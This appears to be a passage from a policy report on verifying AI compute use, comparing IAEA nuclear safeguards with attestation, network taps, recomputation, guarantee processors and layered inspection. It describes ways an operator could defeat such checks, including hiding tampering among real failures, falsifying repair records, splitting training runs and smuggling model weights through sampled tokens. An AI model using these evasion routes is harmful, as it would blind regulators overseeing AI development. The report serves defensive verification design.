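Nuclear plants also offer a model for this. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes "mailbox declarations", in which an operator reports its activities to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time. A fuel plant might report its receipts, products and shipments every day, and inspectors can then visit at short notice to check them. The IAEA also has systems that automatically match the events an operator declares with those that safeguards equipment records.

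A regulator could test an AI operator's log in similar ways. If the operator blames an update, the affected servers should show the same measurement and fail in the order of the rollout. If it reports replacing a GPU, the new serial number should appear in the chip maker's records, and it should be able to produce the old GPU. These tests make it harder to invent an event, but an operator could also cause a real one. It could send a faulty update to 2,000 servers and tamper with ten of them while the regulator was dealing with the rest. Every entry in its log would be true, but the log would omit the tampering.

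The two sides could also agree in advance to disclose information in stages. The operator might first report how many servers failed, then reveal the measurements those servers had in common, then open the full reports, and finally let inspectors examine the disks in a controlled room. The first or second step would resolve most failures. Under the draft, such a procedure should reliably end with a finding of either technical error or malice, but each step reveals more about the data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses this transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the transparency needed to show compliance makes them less secure. An operator could use that argument to stop just before the step that would reveal its violation, so the agreement has to specify the consequences of refusing.

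The evidence also has to survive until the operator reaches the later steps. The regulator could require the operator to remove a failed server's disk before reimaging it. Keeping one disk from each of 100 daily failures for 30 days would take 3,000 disks, a small expense for a fleet of that size. But unless an inspector is present, the regulator has only the operator's word that the stored disk came from the failed server.

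A deadline stops an operator from delaying an explanation indefinitely, but a fixed number of days would suit some failures much better than others. Ten servers with 80 GPUs in total would need about 145 days to complete a forbidden computation of 10^24 operations, while a hall of 10,000 GPUs would need 28 hours. If the regulator wants an explanation before the affected machines could have done a tenth of that computation, it can give the ten servers 14 days but the hall less than three hours. It also has to add up the time across incidents, or an operator could evade the deadline with a series of short failures.

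On-site follow-up depends least on the operator's word, because inspectors can check the seals, compare serial numbers and copy the disks themselves. They can't follow up 100 alarms a day, but they can choose some at random, including ones the operator has already explained. In the example with 100 innocent alarms and ten real ones, ten random follow-ups have a 63% chance of including at least one tampered server.

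Inspectors then have to recognise the tampering, which is difficult if the operator has had time to restore the server. The rules could require the operator to leave chosen servers untouched until the inspectors arrive. Without a seal, a camera or someone on site to confirm that the servers were left alone, the inspectors would again have to trust the operator.

### How the IAEA treats missing material

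The IAEA has to interpret ambiguous discrepancies in nuclear plants all the time. It calls the gap between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's books and the amount physically present "material unaccounted for" (MUF). The IAEA calculates it as:

MUF = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − final inventory

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 200, ships 190 and then measures 507, its MUF is 3 kilograms.

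For countable items such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. For powders and liquids, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF because measurements are never exact. In an AI cluster, a missing GPU is like a missing fuel assembly, because inspectors can count GPUs exactly. Attestation failures are more like MUF in a powder inventory, since even an honest operator will have some.

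With powders and liquids, the IAEA tests whether measurement error could explain the gap. Under the standards it uses, the expected uncertainty is 0.2% for uranium enrichment plants and 1% for plants that reprocess plutonium. Before the test, it chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, generally a small one such as 1%.

A regulator could apply the same kind of test to the fleet's daily total instead of judging every machine separately. A 1% false alarm rate would then produce three or four false alarms a year instead of 36,500. The regulator could also add up failures over several periods and look for trends, as the IAEA does with MUF. In the earlier example, ten extra failures a day are hard to notice on any one day, but after 30 days there would be 300 more than the expected 3,000. That excess is about 5.5 standard deviations if failures are independent, so the regulator would first have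 to group failures with a common cause.

These tests can't identify the cause of a particular gap. According to *Statistical analysis nuclear material accountancy*, operators have no accredited way to tell whether the gap came from measurement error or from something else, such as a clerical mistake or theft. They can only predict how large a gap their measurement system is likely to produce.

A plant operator can remove an amount of nuclear material small enough to pass for measurement error, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The operator can also enter false figures for waste or losses to bring MUF to a convenient value, and the IAEA calls such unverified entries "MUF tuners". False repair records could hide tampered servers in the same way.

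An AI operator could do this even more easily, because its normal failure rate depends partly on how carefully it tests its software. It could release poorly tested updates for several months and then argue that a high failure rate is normal. The IAEA compares a plant's uncertainty with international standards, and a regulator could similarly compare an operator's failure rate with those of other operators.

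Nuclear inspectors have another advantage over a regulator of AI clusters. A broken seal or a failed camera doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and inspectors can find out by measuring the material again. If a server sent no attestations for six hours, a regulator could measure its software again afterward, but that wouldn't show what the server computed during those hours. The regulator would need a separate record from that time, such as power readings or network traffic.

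### From discrepancy to anomaly

The IAEA first treats an inconsistency as a "safeguards implementation issue" that calls for clarification or follow-up, rather than as a violation. It then assesses whether the issue could be an anomaly, which is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or an issue that limits the IAEA's ability to draw a conclusion about the state. Examples of anomalies include refusing inspectors access, tampering with their equipment and departing significantly from the agreed way of keeping records.

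The IAEA also lists being unable to meet a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason". A regulator of AI clusters could use a similar category for a hall whose attestations repeatedly go missing. The regulator would report that it can't confirm what the hall was doing, without having to prove that the operator meant to cheat. The operator would then have a reason to fix even innocent faults.

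Such a ladder works only if officials are willing to use it. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* criticises the IAEA for being reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations. At plutonium plants in Japan and Europe, this reluctance led to standoffs that left anomalies unresolved for years or even decades. An AI regulator that took as long to act would be too late to stop a three-month training run.

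### Equipment that the operator owns or shares

Attestation also requires the regulator to rely on equipment inside the operator's servers. The IAEA sometimes shares equipment with a plant operator or national authority, mainly to save money and effort and to reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. Under the conditions Tolk and Zendel describe, the equipment stays under seal, and the other party can't open it unless the IAEA is present. The IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and software patch. The other party may have to wait for the data and may never receive some of it.

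Partners find these limits frustrating and ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that trusting a partner would often let it alter the equipment or data, which would cast doubt on the IAEA's conclusions. Unless the IAEA's Director General orders otherwise, inspectors must view the partner as a potential adversary. Inspectors assume the partner has a state's resources, can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on, and can make exact counterfeits of damaged enclosures.

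Sharing data creates a further risk, because a partner that knows when the equipment has failed could exploit the outage. An AI operator will usually know when one of its servers can't report. The regulator could reduce this risk by installing a second, independent sensor whose condition the operator can't see.

The IAEA may use data from an operator's own untrusted equipment to check whether other evidence is consistent. It might rely on such data more if additional measures ensure the data is authentic. By that standard, attestation reports from an operator's servers would start out as supporting information. The chip's signature would help authenticate them, but only if inspectors had sealed the server.

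The rule about patches would be much harder to follow. If an inspectorate had to install every update itself, it couldn't keep up with weekly releases on 10,000 servers. It could manage the updates for a small number of its own devices that rarely need new software.

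## What an outside authority can use instead

Fleet attestation is most useful to a regulator that already has power over the operator. A national agency can demand a company's documents, question its employees under oath, fine it and prosecute its managers. Such an agency can therefore accept attestation that a determined operator could forge, as long as the forgery is likely to leave evidence for investigators.

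### Attestation backed by the law

Suppose a company declares that a cluster only answers users' requests, but secretly trains a model on it. A manager can sign one false declaration and later call it a misunderstanding. If the company must also provide attestation, its staff have to steal keys from servers or alter software, and then send the regulator false reports every day. That takes more people, and it leaves behind purchase records, messages and opened servers. If investigators find any of these, the company can no longer plausibly blame a mistake.

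Petrie and Aarne (2025) make a similar point in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They doubt that software running in trusted execution environments (TEEs) would withstand a sophisticated operator with unrestricted physical access, but think it may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack the checks.

The chance that somebody reports a scheme rises quickly with the number of accomplices. If each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18% with ten accomplices and 64% with 50. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A violator would involve far fewer people than that and choose them carefully. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the work, which would leave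 fewer people who could report a violation.

A regulator can make it easier for employees to report false declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. A technician who knows that hall 3 trains models could then notice if the company had declared it as inference only. They also suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that an employer can't easily silence a witness.

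If a developer rents its GPUs, the cloud company's billing records give the regulator a second account of how many chip-hours the developer used. Ansari rates this method as currently deployable. It doesn't cover developers that own their data centres, and those that rent can spread their work over several clouds. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND in which a developer hides a training run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations as 58 separate jobs of 10^22.

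Outside auditors could also examine such records. An auditor who can read the raw logs and question the engineers would have much of the context that a remote regulator lacks when servers fail attestation. But an auditor hired by the company has a financial incentive to please it. A regulator could reduce that conflict of interest by licensing the auditors or choosing them itself.

### How strong is the adversary?

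Ansari sorts the adversaries described earlier into three tiers, with companies at the bottom, well-funded groups in permissive countries in the middle, and states at the top. The middle tier can extract a key by measuring a chip's power draw, or disturb its voltage so that a false signature passes.

Almost any company can afford the 2025 attacks on attestation keys, so a company is easier to deter than a state mainly because courts, auditors and its own employees can expose it. If its government wants it to cheat, those protections disappear, and the company should be classed with states.

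Ansari rates workload attestation with trusted execution environments as a strong fit for domestic regulation but only "applicable with caveats" for a treaty. Cloud companies' records fall from a strong fit to limited use. Treaties depend more on physical inspection and on methods that still need research, such as cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari warns governments not to pass laws that assume these methods already exist.

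### Adding rules to private inference

Gloria Z proposes adding governance rules to the software behind private AI services such as WhatsApp's. The inference program would:

- pass every request through safety filters, and send suspicious ones to another private system that decides what to do about them
- check that a user has permission, for example with a proof of age that doesn't reveal the user's name
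- record how much computing power each job used, and regularly add a summary to a log that nobody can secretly alter.

An auditor would review the program and then request attestation from every server running it, to check how the service treats users' data without reading the data. Gloria Z worries that governments will otherwise present mass surveillance as necessary for AI safety.

A national regulator could probably adopt this fairly soon, because companies have built many of the parts for commercial reasons. But the regulator would need to watch for complacency. Gloria Z, imagining how an attacker would proceed, would first look for neglected updates, ignored key revocations and signature checks that no longer work.

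Two weaknesses remain. Every report still depends on the chip makers' keys, and each report covers only one virtual machine, so the operator can run another beside it. Gloria Z thinks engineers can fix most of the security problems with enough effort, but sees no settled design for proving that the declared jobs account for all the computing power.

An outside authority can get a partial check by testing what is in a GPU's memory. The auditor sends an unpredictable challenge that the GPU can answer only by computing with the declared model's weights. Suppose the GPU reads its own memory 50 times as fast as it can load data from elsewhere. If the operator has replaced the declared model with another, the GPU has to reload the declared weights before it can answer, and the answer arrives noticeably late. The test doesn't show what the GPU does between challenges.

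### Attesting the building as well

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation from individual chips to a whole data centre. The operator would combine its machines' reports with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls, and outsiders could examine all three.

A regulator who combines attestation reports with access logs and camera footage could learn things that the reports alone don't show. Suppose a server stops reporting at 14:10 and returns at 14:50 with the correct measurements. With only the attestation reports, the regulator would see a 40-minute gap followed by a pass. The access log shows that two technicians entered the hall at 14:05, and the footage shows whether they replaced a power supply or attached equipment to the memory.

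Operators already have most of the necessary components, but Aarne calls the current arrangement a patchwork. Joining them requires research and, just as importantly, precise standards, because a law can't require "verifiable security" without specifying what that means. A national regulator could write such standards into a licence. Rival states would still have to worry that the cameras depend on the operator for power.

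### Recording what leaves the cluster

Rival states therefore need evidence that doesn't originate in the operator's chips. One source is the network. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway between an AI cluster and the outside world, built around taps, which are devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable. It works like this:

1. All traffic into and out of the cluster passes through the gateway.
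2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet where the operator could hide a message, such as padding and freely chosen connection numbers. Random values come from both sides jointly, so neither can choose them. The gateway also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals little.
3. A processor that the regulator trusts hashes the packets' contents and sends the regulator the hashes.
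4. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the operator a copy of that message. The operator can then confirm that it contains only hashes.
5. The regulator later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching traffic inside a secure facility, where computers compare it with the declared work.

Each side relies on its own processors and on simple optical parts that both can inspect, not on chip makers' certificates. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the cluster handles.

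The taps show only what crossed the cluster's boundary, so an operator could still train a forbidden model inside it. Sending the model out over the network would be difficult, but staff could carry it out on a disk unless guards stopped them. Taps on the cables between GPUs could reveal the training itself. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest version of these taps would require redesigning proprietary hardware that sits next to the AI chips or in the same package.

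The answers that a language model sends to users are the biggest leak in the design. The model chooses its words partly at random, so an operator can encode a secret file in the choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if the regulator reruns the answers but accepts small differences, the operator can still hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of one). With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Cutting answers short and blaming hardware faults would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

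Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the gateway in software but haven't tested the hardware. Their simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while one typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Engineers have built faster versions of the individual parts. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a few months' salaries for a small team.

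*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes such taps the main source of evidence in a complete inspection system. The draft aims for equipment that inspectors could add to existing clusters within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The equipment only works with an inspectorate on site, because the design assumes that somebody continuously watches who enters the building, which devices they touch and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds.

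### Recomputing a sample

The regulator could close most of the leak in the models' answers if it could reproduce them exactly. Exact reproduction is difficult because computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its software and on how many requests it is handling. The same question can therefore produce slightly different values, and a cheating operator can blame a mismatch on rounding.

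In June 2026, Cankaya showed that this excuse is usually unnecessary. NVIDIA GPUs running ordinary inference software gave bit-for-bit identical results under the same conditions, except with certain programs that let parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

Cankaya then wrote an emulator that reproduces the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor, and used it to predict the results of Qwen3-4B, a small language model built from alternating attention and feed-forward blocks. For the feed-forward block, every intermediate value matched on four types of GPU (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the more complicated attention block, none of 71 million values differed.

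A regulator could use this to check inference without owning the same GPUs. For each job, the operator would record:

- the type of GPU
- the exact model weights
- how it divided the model among GPUs
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch, meaning the group that the GPU processed together.

The operator would also commit to a hash of one value from late in the computation. The regulator would pick jobs at random, rerun them inside a secure facility and compare the hashes. A mismatch would mean that the record was wrong or something had malfunctioned, and rounding could no longer explain it.

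Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would keep about three server processors busy for a day. Emulating the order of additions would multiply this by at least ten, to about 30 processors. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead of emulating AI chips at about 10,000 times, which would mean about 30,000 processors. Cankaya's emulator reproduces only the chip's arithmetic, which may explain much of the difference, but a regulator should test the lower estimate before relying on it.

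Exact recomputation can also reveal hidden work, because adding an undeclared request to a batch often changes the rounding of the others. In Cankaya's experiments, however, batch size stopped affecting how the GPU processed a prompt once the prompt exceeded about 4,000 tokens, and prompts in one large usage study averaged about 5,400. Batch size affected the results more reliably while the model was generating its answer. Some newer software gives the same result for every batch size, so a regulator that wants to detect hidden work this way would have to forbid such software.

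The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most frontier models are of this type. Cankaya found that several mixture-of-experts models gave repeatable results on real GPUs and expects the emulator to extend to them.

Cankaya did not test training, where software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Older proposals for checking training accept approximate matches. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals, and the regulator reruns the training from one saved copy to the next. A developer might be able to fake saved copies that pass, and Ansari notes that nobody has proved the current schemes secure. The reruns also need a lot of computing power. Repeating 1% of a training run of 10^26 operations takes 10^24 operations, so the regulator's own rerun would reach the strict treaty threshold used earlier.

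### A processor beside the chip

A regulator could avoid rerunning so much work if it had a trustworthy observer next to each AI chip. This is the purpose of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) mentioned earlier, which put a "guarantee processor" and the AI chip inside one secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne prefer a version in which all data entering or leaving the chip has to pass through this processor. A check on the size of a training run would then go roughly as follows:

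1. The guarantee processor watches the data and estimates how many operations the chip performs.
2. It encrypts and signs what it sends to the guarantee processors on other chips, so that the operator can't alter their messages.
3. The processors add up their counts without counting the same work twice.
4. They sign a single claim, such as "this model was trained with less than X operations". The regulator doesn't learn the exact number or anything about the method.

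The AI chip doesn't have to report on itself, which is an advantage over ordinary attestation. But both sides have to trust the guarantee processor and its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would publish the design and compare randomly chosen chips with it. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different makers and accepting the majority result. The working draft's doubts about hidden backdoors, described earlier, still apply.

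Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the processor into the leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. Adding the processor to existing machines would be faster. They see the network card as a promising place for it, because the card handles the traffic between servers, and owners can sometimes replace it, as Amazon does in some NVIDIA systems. But the GPUs inside a server have their own faster connections, and that traffic doesn't pass through the network card. A separate plug-in card could read a GPU's memory directly, but when Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing, which keeps cloud companies from reading their customers' data, blocked such reads.

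The existing prototype measures only power. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attack, and that nobody had published how much sending all of a chip's data through another processor reduces performance. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

None of these methods is ready to carry a treaty alone, so Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

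- security features in the AI chips, including attestation
- network taps
- power meters and other sensors, combined with recomputation
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services.

An operator that trained a forbidden model would have to forge the attestation reports, explain the power use, disguise the traffic and keep its staff quiet, all without contradicting itself. If each of the six layers of verification had an independent 30% chance of detecting the training, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. But independence is hard to achieve in a building the operator controls. If one break-in to the monitoring equipment defeated all three technical layers, the three layers that depend on people would still have a 66% chance of detecting the training.

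States could also use human sources sooner than the technical layers, because whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified with the technical layers, but they expect operators to be able to get around those layers until researchers have made substantial progress. They are especially wary of security features in the AI chips themselves. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies, and millions of insecure chips might need replacing. External sensors are easier to add and improve, but less precise.

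Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more physical access can often make up for immature technology. For example, instead of waiting years for chips that securely report their own location, states could send inspectors now to count chips and install cameras. But the methods that need the least research also require the most access by foreign inspectors, so whether states will accept those inspectors becomes a more urgent political question.

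Scher and Thiergart also favour a simple network restriction that wouldn't require the operator to show anyone its code. Inspectors would divide a cluster into pods of, say, 128 GPUs, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers but not the large updates that GPUs exchange during training.

Newer training methods weaken this idea because they exchange updates less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers combined updates only once every 38 minutes. A pod that sent a 20-gigabyte update that often, enough for a 10-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, would need an average of only 70 megabits a second. A pod of 128 GPUs sending answers to users could produce about 410 megabits a second, based on the figures Cankaya and colleagues use, because each token travels with about 200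 bytes of formatting. A limit high enough for those answers would also allow the training traffic. Removing the formatting would reduce the answers to about 8 megabits a second, so the limit could be much tighter.

A perfectly isolated pod of 128 GPUs, each running at 10^15 operations a second, can still do 10^24 operations of training in 90 days. Bandwidth limits are therefore better suited to preventing very large runs than to enforcing the strict threshold.

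### Paying somebody to break it

Designers of verification systems tend to test them against the attacks they have thought of. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to have outsiders attack a complete system while it monitors real work. The system is supposed to verify where GPUs are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. A government-funded research institute will host it on two servers with eight H100 GPUs each.

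Lucid Computing combines several of the methods described above. A small control module starts before the server, checks the server's firmware and signs readings of its power use. The processors and GPUs attest to the loaded model. A programmable network card limits and records traffic, and another computer in the cluster compares this evidence with a signed description of the job.

The host institute decides how to attack the system, and Lucid Computing doesn't see the test plan in advance. The attackers will try to forge attestation reports, swap firmware, falsify power readings, send hidden messages through the network and tamper with the hardware. The two sides will agree on publication rules beforehand and will publish failures as well as successes.

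Lucid Computing has announced an 18-month plan but no results. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because the location checks and power monitoring it develops could become more valuable if the system survives the tests. The institute controls those tests, which is a sensible safeguard.

Lucid Computing's system is far from what a treaty would need. The company aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%, but in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, 10% is 1,000 GPUs, which could perform 10^24 operations in 12 days. Random errors would partly cancel out across many servers, but an operator could exploit an error that always went in the same direction. Lucid Computing says that the system is not ready for a treaty, that scaling it from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem, and that it can't detect undeclared machines.

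### Which parts carry over

A national regulator can keep much of the attestation system that Google and Microsoft use, provided it takes over the list of machines and the right to decide which software is acceptable. Rival states can keep less of it, and would use the operator's attestation reports mainly to look for contradictions with evidence from taps, recomputation and inspectors.

| Part of fleet attestation | National regulator and a company | Rival states |
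|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Needs a new owner. Chip makers still certify the keys, but the regulator keeps the list of machines. | Needs a new owner. Inspectors record and seal each machine, and a maker's certificate alone is not enough. |
| Measured boot | Carries over unchanged. The regulator also has to learn what the measured software does. | Drops out as proof of what ran. The reports can still support or contradict other evidence. |
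| Signed policy | Needs a new owner. The regulator signs it, using chip makers' reference values and its own reviews of the operator's software. | Needs a new owner. The treaty's parties agree on permitted models and workloads, and check the operator's declarations against them. |
| Credentials | Drop out as a penalty, because the operator issues them. Fines, permits and prosecution replace them. | Drop out, unless states accept chips that need a jointly issued licence. |
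| Repair loop | Carries over unchanged. The operator repairs its own servers, and auditors examine the records. | Needs a new owner. Inspectors preserve the evidence and check a repaired server before it returns to the list. |
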